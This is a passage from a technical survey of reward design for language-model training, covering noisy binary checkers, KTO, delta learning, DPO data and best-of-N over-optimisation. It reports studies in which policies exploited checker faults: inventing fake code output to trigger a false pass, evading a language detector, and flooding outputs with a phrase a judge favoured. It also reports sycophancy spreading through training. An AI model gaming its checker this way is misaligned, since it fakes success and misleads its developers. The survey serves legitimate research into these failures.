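False passes and false fails can differ even when J is equal. In the Python experiments at J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, against 20.8 with a clean checker. The theory suggests that this depends on the policy's ability. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of the scores, so the gap between correct and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Consider a policy that answers correctly 10% of the time and two checkers with J = 0.3, one of which passes 70% of wrong answers while the other fails 70% of correct ones. The gap is about 0.7 with the false passes and 1.8 with the false fails, so false passes slow learning more.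 For a policy that is correct 90% of the time, the two numbers change places. (This calculation assumes plenty of samples. In a small group, a checker that fails most correct answers may leave a weak policy with no passes at all.)

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real checkers' errors are seldom random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added various systematic faults to an exact checker of arithmetic answers and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models answered about 20% of the sums correctly at the start and reached about 90% when trained with the unmodified checker.

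Systematic false fails only delayed training if the policy could avoid them. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using the format and then improved as usual. They also learned arithmetic when the checker rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to evade the language detector by repeating English words, though neither result would suit a user who wanted readable English. False fails did more harm when the policy could not avoid them. If a checker rejects everything in one subject, the policy learns nothing about that subject.

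Systematic false passes were more dangerous. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the right number. By about step 50 it was passing almost everything the models wrote, and their accuracy stopped rising. Another accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when that word was "Certainly", but it fell to 0.6% when the word was "python", because the policy then learned to write imitation code and invent the code's output.

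These outcomes depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. The error rate at the start of training did not predict them. The policy could easily put "Certainly" before a correct calculation, but when it used "python" it answered in a way that was nearly always wrong. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong numbers that the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer false passes, yet the models did worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

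The faults in these experiments were artificial, but policies have exploited natural ones too. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy was trained against a language-model judge until 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:". Policies do not always exploit false passes, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tasks whose tests were too weak to catch some wrong programs. The tests still separated right from wrong on average, so in theory wrong programs would not spread. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems, and that false passes did not become more common over 800 training steps. A false pass seems to be dangerous mainly when the policy can find an easy, repeatable way to produce it.

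### Why precision may matter more than recall

A checker's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. One argument for prioritizing precision is that more sampling can make up for low recall. Suppose a policy answers correctly 20% of the time and a checker accepts 10% of correct answers and no wrong ones. The developer needs 50 attempts on average to get an accepted answer, instead of 5 with a perfect checker, but every accepted answer is correct. If the checker instead accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, 29% of the accepted answers are wrong, and more sampling does not reduce that share.

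Low recall is also easier to repair than false passes, which a developer has to find by auditing the answers that passed. For low recall, the developer can send some of the rejected answers to a second checker. Cai and colleagues do this during training to estimate the false-fail rate and correct the updates for it.

The argument has limits. Extra sampling cannot recover a type of correct answer that the checker always rejects, and a developer with a fixed budget may be unable to run the extra attempts. In one comparison in Gupta and Joshi's survey, fixing a rule-based checker's false fails raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Precision also depends on the policy. If the policy in the example were correct only 2% of the time, the checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers would have a precision of 17% instead of 71%. With a weak policy, the checker must therefore be much stricter for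 its passes to be equally trustworthy.

Gupta and Joshi note that some researchers tell developers to put precision first, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J. The two recommendations suit different kinds of error. When errors are random, J measures how much useful signal remains, and a developer might reasonably accept a few more false passes to avoid many false fails. When a policy can learn to trigger false passes, their initial rate is a poor predictor of their eventual rate, and the case for precision is much stronger.

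### Learning from single labels

Human feedback can be binary too. *KTO* (2024), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, introduced a training method that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each output, not a comparison between outputs. The method is named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

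KTO gives each output the implicit score s = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), as DPO does apart from the factor β. It compares s with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the whole policy has moved from the starting model. The loss is

λ_D × (1 − σ(β(s − z))) for a desirable output, and
λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − s))) for an undesirable one.

Training therefore moves desirable outputs above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. Developers can use the weights λ_D and λ_U to compensate for having many more labels of one kind. If the policy raises a desirable output's probability by changing everything it writes, the reference point z also rises and the loss hardly improves.

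The reference point plays a similar role to the average in policy gradient training. The loss is steepest when s equals z and flattens on both sides. Once β(s − z) has fallen to −4, an undesirable output has only about 7% of the influence it would have at the reference point. KTO therefore gives little weight to poor outputs that the policy has already learned to avoid, and it never compares two poor outputs to determine which is worse.

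According to *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a different training method, KTO has matched or exceeded DPO without paired data, even with very unbalanced labels. Researchers have since extended KTO to diffusion language models (2025) and to code, using feedback from running the programs (2026). This suggests that much of the value of preference data comes from showing roughly which outputs to encourage. It does not show that order among poor outputs is worthless, because a pair of outputs that differ in quality also shows the policy which is better. If a developer makes the labels by splitting up preference pairs and marks every chosen output as desirable, training will also encourage bad answers that were chosen over worse ones.

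### Telling good answers from excellent ones

One objection to the boundary view is that a binary reward cannot make a policy prefer an excellent answer to an adequate one. This limitation matters a great deal for essays and medical answers, but hardly at all for many arithmetic and programming problems, where the user only wants a correct answer.

A theoretical result from Rad and colleagues strengthens the objection. Under a binary reward, GRPO without a KL penalty concentrates on whichever type of correct answer was most common at the start. Suppose the policy's acceptable answers have qualities 7, 8 and 9, in shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. A type's share grows only if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.46 here. The answers of quality 7 therefore displace the better ones, even though the checker has made no mistake.

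A KL penalty prevents this, at least for a policy that reaches the optimum. Answers with equal scores then keep their original proportions, so one can calculate how much the missing order lowers the win rate. In Zhang and colleagues' idealised setting, a perfect graded reward gives a win rate of 0.807 at β = 0.2. At the same KL divergence, a perfect binary reward gives 0.746 if it passes the better half of the starting model's outputs and 0.774 if it passes the best third. A well-placed boundary thus achieves most of the improvement over the starting model's 0.5.

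The larger problem comes later, when nearly every output passes and the policy can learn little more from the binary reward. The developer can then raise the boundary. If each round of training ended with the policy writing only the better half of its previous outputs, in the same relative proportions, average quality would go from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.94. Binary verdicts can therefore take a policy from good answers to excellent ones, as long as the developer keeps raising the boundary. But someone has to judge which half of a strong policy's answers is better, and by the third round this requires the fine judgments about good answers that Zhang and colleagues call for.

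## The view that the order among poor outputs carries useful information

A developer can raise the boundary between good and bad outputs as a policy improves, but the policy learns nothing from a binary reward until some of its outputs pass. Ranking poor outputs could address this problem. Some failures are closer to success than others, so a policy trained on the ranking might improve before it produces any good outputs. Several experiments suggest that a learner trained this way can even outperform the best example in its training data.

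### Extrapolating from ranked failures

The idea is older than its use in language models. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task and then trains a policy to maximise it. Most early methods looked for a reward function under which the demonstrations were nearly optimal, so poor demonstrations led to a poor policy. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

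T-REX starts with a few demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to score each moment of a demonstration so that better demonstrations have higher total scores. The training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on short clips from pairs of demonstrations. Suppose three games of Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, end with 10, 20 and 30 points. Imitating the best game would earn about 30 points. A reward function that fits the ranking probably rewards every brick knocked out, so it would score a 200-point game above all three, even though nobody has demonstrated one.

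For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents. In the best of three training runs, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than twice as high as it in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX scored 221. An imitation method scored below the average demonstration in every game.

The ranking did not have to be very accurate. On a simulated hopping robot, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When paid workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, their rankings agreed with the true scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrations in five of the eight games. On most of the robot tasks, it was enough to assume that an agent's demonstrations improved as it trained.

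T-REX scored nothing in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner. In Q*bert, T-REX scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration, but the learned reward correlated poorly with the true score, and the policy had found a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained. Extrapolating from poor examples means guessing what better ones look like. The guess is good where more of the same thing keeps being better, as with breaking bricks in Breakout, but there is less reason to trust it for a legal argument or a diagnosis.

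### Training on wrong answers only

Yao and colleagues tried something similar with language models, with no correct answers in the training data. They chose four tasks where one can measure how wrong an answer is. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. For a factual puzzle with three blanks, the measure is the share of blanks filled correctly, and for a biography it is the share of claims that Wikipedia passages support. For commonsense questions, another model rates how plausible each answer is.

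Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each wrote ten answers per question, and the researchers discarded the correct ones. Language models then ranked the wrong answers in pairs, because on an unsolved problem nobody could measure how wrong each answer was. Accuracy across all the ranking methods averaged 55%, not much better than chance. The best method reached 70.9%. It had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 5 and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps.

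Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 ranked pairs per experiment. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the tasks and ranking methods. The model's remaining wrong answers were less wrong, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. For comparison, they also trained on pairs of wrong answers in their true order, according to each task's measure, and on pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The table gives the trained model's accuracy when the pairs included answers from all three models.

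| Task | Before training | Wrong answers, GPT-4o's widest gaps | Wrong answers, true order | Correct over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual puzzle | 55.5% | 56.5% | 58.1% | 78.7% |
| Commonsense | 66.9% | 67.7% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 30.3% | 22.6% | 26.8% |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 12.9% | 8.6% | not tried |

Pairs with a correct answer were much more useful on average, raising accuracy by 13.4 points over three tasks, against about 6 points for pairs of wrong answers ranked by GPT-4o. But almost all of the difference comes from the factual puzzle, where Llama was already right more than half the time. On the shortest-path task, where Llama usually failed, pairs of wrong answers did slightly better. They did far better when Llama generated all the answers, raising accuracy to 29.2%, compared with 15.3% for correct-over-wrong pairs. This fits the view that order among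 poor outputs matters most to a policy that rarely succeeds. Each test set had only about 60 questions or fewer, however, so the result from one task is weak evidence.

Wrong answers sometimes improved without much gain in accuracy. On two related tasks outside the training data, the quality of the wrong answers rose by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

A later experiment makes it less clear what a model learns from such pairs. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a small Nemotron model and used them to train a larger one with DPO. They tried all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions as the preferred and rejected responses. The larger model started at about 71.1% and finished between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination, including the one that preferred an incorrect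 solution to a correct one. Wrong-over-wrong pairs therefore helped too, but the correctness of the final answers can't account for most of the gain. The preferred solutions may have been better reasoned in some way that the final answers don't show.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues extended the argument from wrong answers to weak ones. Under their delta learning hypothesis, a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even when imitating the weak answer would make the model worse.

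Their simplest test measures quality by the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally writes 5.9 such sections per answer. When the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate answers with three sections, the number fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer answers with three sections to answers with two, the number rose to 81.1. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairing answers that both had three sections left it almost unchanged at 6.1, so the difference within each pair caused the change. The result is also a small case of over-optimisation. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading because the pairs favoured more sections without setting a limit.

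The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. The developers of Tülu 3 built their preference data by having GPT-4o judge answers from strong models. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small models in the same family and always labelled the larger model's answer "chosen". The table compares average scores on 11 standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

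| Preference data | The chosen answers' model | Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several, up to 72B | 63.0 |

In the first Qwen row, Tülu improved by 2.1 points after learning from answers by a model that scores 11.4 points below Tülu's starting score. The best pair worked as well as the original data without using any model larger than 3B to write or judge answers.

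But these answers were weak only by comparison with Tülu's. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave the 3B Qwen model's answers an average of 3.98, against 4.44 for the chosen answers in the original data. Many of them must have been acceptable, and a good share of the pairs probably contained one good answer and one poor one. The Qwen models are also unusually strong in mathematics. The 3B model scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where Tülu started at 31.2, so Tülu was learning mathematics from a better model. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is a cleaner case because Llama 3.2 3B was very slightly worse than Tülu on it. Training on Llama's answers still raised Tülu's accuracy from 76.0% to 81.5%. The experiments therefore show that a model can surpass the answers it learns from, but they are weaker evidence that it needs to be trained on which of two unacceptable answers is worse.

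### Why a weak contrast can point the right way

To explain the effect, Geng and colleagues analysed a much simpler learner, a classifier that sorts points into two classes by which side of a plane they fall on. A vector perpendicular to the plane describes the classifier, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between this vector and the correct one, θ*. Accuracy is 50% at 90 degrees and 80% at 36 degrees. Two teachers, a stronger one with vector θ_c and a weaker one with vector θ_r, label each point. Training makes the student classifier more likely to give the stronger teacher's label and less likely to give the weaker teacher's.

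Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, each step moves the student's vector in the direction

θ_c − θ_r (with both vectors scaled to length 1).

The part of this difference that lies along θ* is cos(angle of θ_c) − cos(angle of θ_r), which is positive whenever the stronger teacher really is more accurate, however bad both teachers are. The rest consists of the teachers' errors, which do harm if they align with the student's errors. They seldom align, because random errors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

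The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. In that example, with all the errors exactly at right angles, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training continues, the teachers' errors dominate and accuracy falls towards 57%, below that of either teacher. The student does much better when the teachers' errors point in similar directions, because shared errors largely cancel in the subtraction. If they point in exactly the same direction, the student's accuracy approaches 85%. That may be one reason to choose both teachers from the same model family.

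A second result describes what DPO itself learns. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, consider a data set in which the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l. They prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β).

An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. The formula does not include the answer's quality, so a contrast between two weak sources can work. The exponent amplifies small contrasts, whether they reflect sound reasoning or bad habits. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range for β. Suppose bullet points appear in 30% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, and the answers do not differ in any other way. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using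 bullet points by about 220, so a policy that used them in half its answers would end up using them in more than 99%.

### Whether the better answer in a pair has to be good

Pan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the quality of the chosen answers largely decides the result and the quality of the rejected ones matters little, which seems to contradict delta learning. They rely partly on a theorem that DPO cannot raise the probability of an excellent answer that is missing from the data. The theorem holds only if learning about one answer has no effect on others. Real networks generalise, as in the bold-headings experiment, where no training pair contained anything like 81 sections.

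Their experiments are harder to dismiss. They started from the same Tülu model as Geng and colleagues, collected five answers to each prompt, and ranked them with a strong reward model. The table shows the results for prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language-model judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of a reference model, with a correction for length, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

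| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 75.8 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 76.9 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 |

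Improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, whereas improving the rejected answer from worst to high lowered the score by only 2.9. In another test, the researchers kept the chosen answers the same and substituted worse rejected ones, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

The second row of the table, however, supports the view that the order among poor outputs carries useful information. Pairs that contained only the two lowest-ranked answers added 13.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.8 for the best pairs, and produced more than half of the best pairs' gain on the other two tests. "Low" is again relative, since the fourth-best of five answers may be acceptable. Results were worse on Open Assistant 2, a much smaller data set, where low-over-worst pairs added 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 but cut the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5.

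Both groups found that widening the gap stops helping much once it is large enough, but they differ on whether improving the chosen answers keeps helping. Geng and colleagues found that the benefit levels off once the chosen answers are about as good as the model's own. The choice of test probably explains part of this difference. In the table, better chosen answers raise the AlpacaEval 2 score steeply but raise GSM8K and IFEval by only about one point. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, most of which have fixed answers. The reward model that sorted the answers may also give high scores to some of the same features as the AlpacaEval 2 judge.

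Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, went further and removed the weak pairs. Before each pass through the data, their method generates a new answer to every prompt and discards the pair if a reward model scores the new answer above the chosen one. Their reasoning is that DPO raises the probability of a chosen answer even when the policy can already do better. In a test on helpfulness dialogues, where a quarter of the answers came from the original data set and the rest from the starting model, filtering raised the win rate against that model from 54.3% to 62.8%.

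This rule would discard many of the pairs that helped Tülu. One explanation is that the weak pairs in these experiments also had little contrast. In another of the data sets, each weak pair consisted of two answers from one model, while each strong pair set the best of 16 answers against a random one from the rest. If quality follows a bell curve, the average quality gap is about two thirds wider in the strong pairs. In those pairs, the chosen answers were better and the gaps were wider, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The models were also small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

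Morimura and colleagues also found that replacing half of a high-quality data set with weak pairs made DPO do worse, while PPO with a reward model trained on the same data did about as well as before. A reward model can learn what separates two poor answers without making either more likely, and its scores then train the policy on the policy's own outputs. Much of the objection to weak pairs is therefore an objection to using them in DPO. Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence with medical reward models, where the one trained on a weak policy's answers outperformed the one trained on a strong model's.

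### Use in later models, and side effects

Developers of some open models have adopted delta learning. The best-known case is the Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI, where several of Geng's co-authors work. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), each preference pair for the reasoning models contains a chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Training the Olmo model further to imitate the 32B model's answers made it worse, while DPO on the pairs made it better. The team filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, since an incorrect rejected answer might provide a useful contrast. For the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, the developers added pairs judged by a language model and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

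Instella-MoE, another open model, reuses the Olmo 3 pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first attempt at DPO that lowered benchmark accuracy. The developers fixed this by switching off the mechanisms that balance work among the model's specialised sub-networks, and a model without such sub-networks did not have the problem. In both projects, however, the chosen answers came from a strong model. The developers adopted the idea that a large, easily produced contrast is enough, and neither project depended on ranking one poor answer above another.

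Labelling answers by model size has a drawback, because two models differ in more than quality. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took a data set in which a language model had ranked answers from many models, and regenerated all the answers with one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised the average score of a 1B OLMo 2 model by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The single pairs also did worse than the original data for models from several other families.

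The researchers trace this to style. If the larger model uses some feature in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r, then a classifier that looks only at this feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|.

With shares of 70% and 30%, the accuracy is 70%, and collecting more data from the same two models doesn't reduce it. The cues were strong in practice, with Qwen3 4B's answer longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of the pairs. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated the chosen mathematics answers from the rejected ones. The students learned to tell chosen answers from rejected ones far more accurately on single-pair data than on the original data, yet their benchmark scores improved less. When Curci and colleagues drew the answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, the average gain rose for three of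 the four students they tested (from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B), but the judged data remained well ahead.

Unwanted behaviour can spread in the same way. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7B Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the Olmo model picked up this tendency from pairs that contained no example of it. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. This roughly fits the formula from Pan and colleagues, in which whatever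 is more common on the chosen side gains probability.

### Fine ranking or a coarse contrast

Labels based on model size don't reflect any judgment of the individual answers, so replacing them with individual judgments should help if a careful ranking of weak answers is valuable. Geng and colleagues relabeled their best data set with GPT-4o, whose labels differed from the size-based ones on about a fifth of the pairs. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 with the size-based labels. This comparison is more direct than the one in Curci and colleagues' study, where the judged data differed from the single-pair data in both the answers and the ranking method.

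Similarly, Yao and colleagues found no significant relationship between how accurately a method ranked wrong answers and how much training improved accuracy. In their experiments with answers from three models, training on the true order added 4.9 points on average, while training on GPT-4o's imperfect ranking added 7.0. GPT-4o's ranking probably did better because its pairs were the tenth with the widest gaps in score, while the true-order data included pairs that barely differed. For biographies, however, more accurate rankings did go with larger gains, perhaps because a biography can be wrong by any amount.

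Random mistakes in a ranking, such as those made by an unreliable checker, mainly slow learning down. If 71% of the pairs are in the right order, they still far outnumber the 29% that are wrong. Differences in style between two models are systematic, so they can do more harm than a much larger number of random mistakes.

However, the two answers in each pair must differ enough in quality. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and measured the average gap in quality with GPT-4o's ratings on a five-point scale. Performance rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made Tülu worse than before. They preferred the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B and 14B models, and the answers on both sides were excellent. Training on these pairings lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers.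 The researchers suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid answers much better than its own.

These experiments support using a coarse contrast that is right on average, but they provide little evidence that a learner benefits from having many poor outputs in exactly the right order. A reward model used in reinforcement learning cannot get its contrast from a difference in size between two models, because it has to compare outputs that all come from one policy. Those outputs tend to be more alike, and in the studies above language models are not yet reliable at comparing them. Even among the pairs with the widest gaps in score, GPT-4o ranked Llama's wrong answers correctly between 53% and 80% of the time, depending on the task, but its own only between 40% and 59%.

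## Misordered and overrated poor outputs: which errors do damage

Language models often fail to identify the worse of two wrong answers, so a reward model will probably misorder many poor outputs. The three views differ on whether this does harm. Best-of-N sampling is the simplest test case because it leaves the policy unchanged. Misordering poor outputs does almost no harm in best-of-N unless N is very small, but overrating one output in a hundred can make selection worse than picking at random.

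### What best-of-N selects

Suppose an output's score is at quantile u, so that it beats a share u of what the policy writes. It wins if the other N − 1 outputs all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N outputs could be the winner, so the score quantile of the selected output has density

N × u^(N−1).

If q(u) is the average true quality of the outputs at score quantile u, the expected quality of the selected output is

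V(N) = ∫₀¹ q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du.

In best-of-64 sampling, the selected output comes from the top 1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%. It comes from the lower half with probability 0.5^64, or about 1 in 18 quintillion. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores can therefore spoil nearly half of all selections, while one confined to the lower half has no practical effect.

The table applies the formula to four reward models. It measures quality in quantiles, so an output picked at random averages 0.5.

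| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 75% | 0.781 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Best half in reverse order | 75% | 0.656 | 0.559 | 0.515 | 0.504 |
| Worst 1% scored above everything else | 98% | 0.771 | 0.803 | 0.520 | 0.082 |

The reward model in the last row ranks 98% of pairs correctly, because few pairs include one of the overrated outputs. Its results peak at nine samples and are worse than random from 69 samples on. The model in the second row ranks a quarter of all pairs incorrectly but does as well as a perfect one from 16 samples on.

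The more samples a developer draws, the rarer overrated outputs have to be. If a share ε of the policy's outputs are overrated and score above everything else, the probability of drawing at least one in N samples is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. To keep that probability below 1% at N = 64, ε must be below about 1 in 6,400. So one thing a reward model must get right about poor outputs is to give almost none of them top scores.

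The quantiles in this argument are relative to the policy. If 20% of a policy's outputs are acceptable, 16 samples are all poor 3% of the time. If 1% are acceptable, all 16 are poor 85% of the time, and the reward model's ranking of the poor outputs then determines which one the user gets.

*Whether or Where?* uses the same formula to work out when drawing more samples can lower quality. An extra sample changes the result only if it outscores all the earlier ones, so its average effect depends on how q(u) changes near u = N/(N + 1). If q(u) never falls as u rises, more sampling never lowers expected quality. If q(u) rises to a single peak and then falls until u = 1, V(N) also rises to a peak and then falls. Testing 32 samples per prompt reveals little about the top 0.1% of scores, because a fault there can change expected quality at N = 32 by at most 3% of the quality range. At N = 1,000,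 such a fault can change expected quality by up to 63% of the range.

### Why more selection can lower quality

Gao and colleagues measured such a decline in 2022, using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to train smaller ones with between 3 million and 3 billion. As they selected more strongly with a small model, the gold score first rose and then fell. They described the curve with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, where the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, the gain in gold score was

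d × (α − β × d),

and for reinforcement learning it was

d × (α − β × log d).

α and β are fitted constants (β is unrelated to the KL penalty). The best-of-N formula, derived from data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

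Gao and colleagues also pointed out that the simplest kind of error cannot produce this decline. Suppose a score is the true quality plus a random error, with both normally distributed and independent. On average, each extra point of score then reflects a fixed fraction of a point of quality,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, a higher score still means higher quality on average, but only half of the gain in score is real. Quality can fall only if the errors follow a different distribution or depend on the output's quality.

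*Whether or Where?* covers the first possibility by comparing three kinds of error. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, with a true value of 1, and half are wrong, with a true value of 0. An answer that scores 10 is either correct, with an error of 9, or wrong, with an error of 10. The chance that it is correct depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9. The table gives this chance at three scores, for errors with a scale of 1.

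| Distribution of the errors | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (light tail) | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace (exponential tail) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tail) | 75% | 60% | 51% |

If the distribution of a reward model's errors has a light tail, each additional point of error is less likely by a growing factor, so a high enough score almost guarantees a correct answer. With an exponential tail, each additional point is less likely by the same factor. A very high score is therefore no better evidence of a correct answer than a fairly high one, and increasing N in best-of-N eventually stops improving the selected output. With a heavy tail, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99. An extreme score therefore carries almost no information about the answer, and the quality of the selected output falls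 back towards that of a random one as N grows.

In simulations with up to 512 samples, the four heaviest-tailed kinds of error always made true quality rise and then fall as the number of samples, N, increased. A better reward model delayed the fall and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tail, raising the correlation between scores and true quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and shrank the later fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. Even a few heavy-tailed errors among light-tailed ones eventually have the same effect, and no finite test can rule this out.

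### When scores are noisiest for poor outputs

Light-tailed errors also do damage if they are larger for poor outputs than for good ones. Suppose half the answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 on average while wrong ones score 0. The errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 1 is then correct 69% of the time, one that scores 3 is correct 45% of the time, and one that scores 6 is correct less than 0.1% of the time. An answer that scores 6 is almost always wrong because 6 is five standard deviations above the mean for correct answers but only three above the mean for wrong ones.

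*Whether or Where?* proves that when errors of this kind are normally distributed, the selected output's quality approaches that of the outputs with the noisiest scores. If those are the worst outputs, best-of-N does far worse than choosing at random. Such noise is plausible in practice because wrong answers range from gibberish to polished arguments with one false step, and a reward model may score the polished ones very highly.

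The researchers simulated reward models whose errors were about seven times as large for the worst outputs as for the best, and varied the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95. At the four lower correlations, the quality of the chosen output rose and then fell as the number of samples increased to 512. At a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at 4 samples and then dropped by 1.94 standard deviations, ending below random choice. At a correlation of 0.8, the reward model had a ranking accuracy of 0.828, yet quality peaked at 32 samples and then fell by 0.60 standard deviations. When the errors were instead largest for the best outputs, quality kept rising up to 512 samples.

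Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same effect as a contest. If a policy answers correctly 20% of the time, 100 samples contain about 20 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. When scores are normally distributed, the highest of n scores is roughly

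μ + σ × √(2 log n),

where μ is their mean and σ is their standard deviation. The means matter most when n is small, but the standard deviations matter more and more as n grows. This gives four patterns.

| | Scores of correct answers vary more | Scores of wrong answers vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher on average | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers score higher on average | Accuracy falls, then recovers | Accuracy keeps falling |

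Whether accuracy rises from one sample to two depends only on how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one, which is what ranking accuracy measures. The spreads decide what happens at large n. In the top right pattern, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one when

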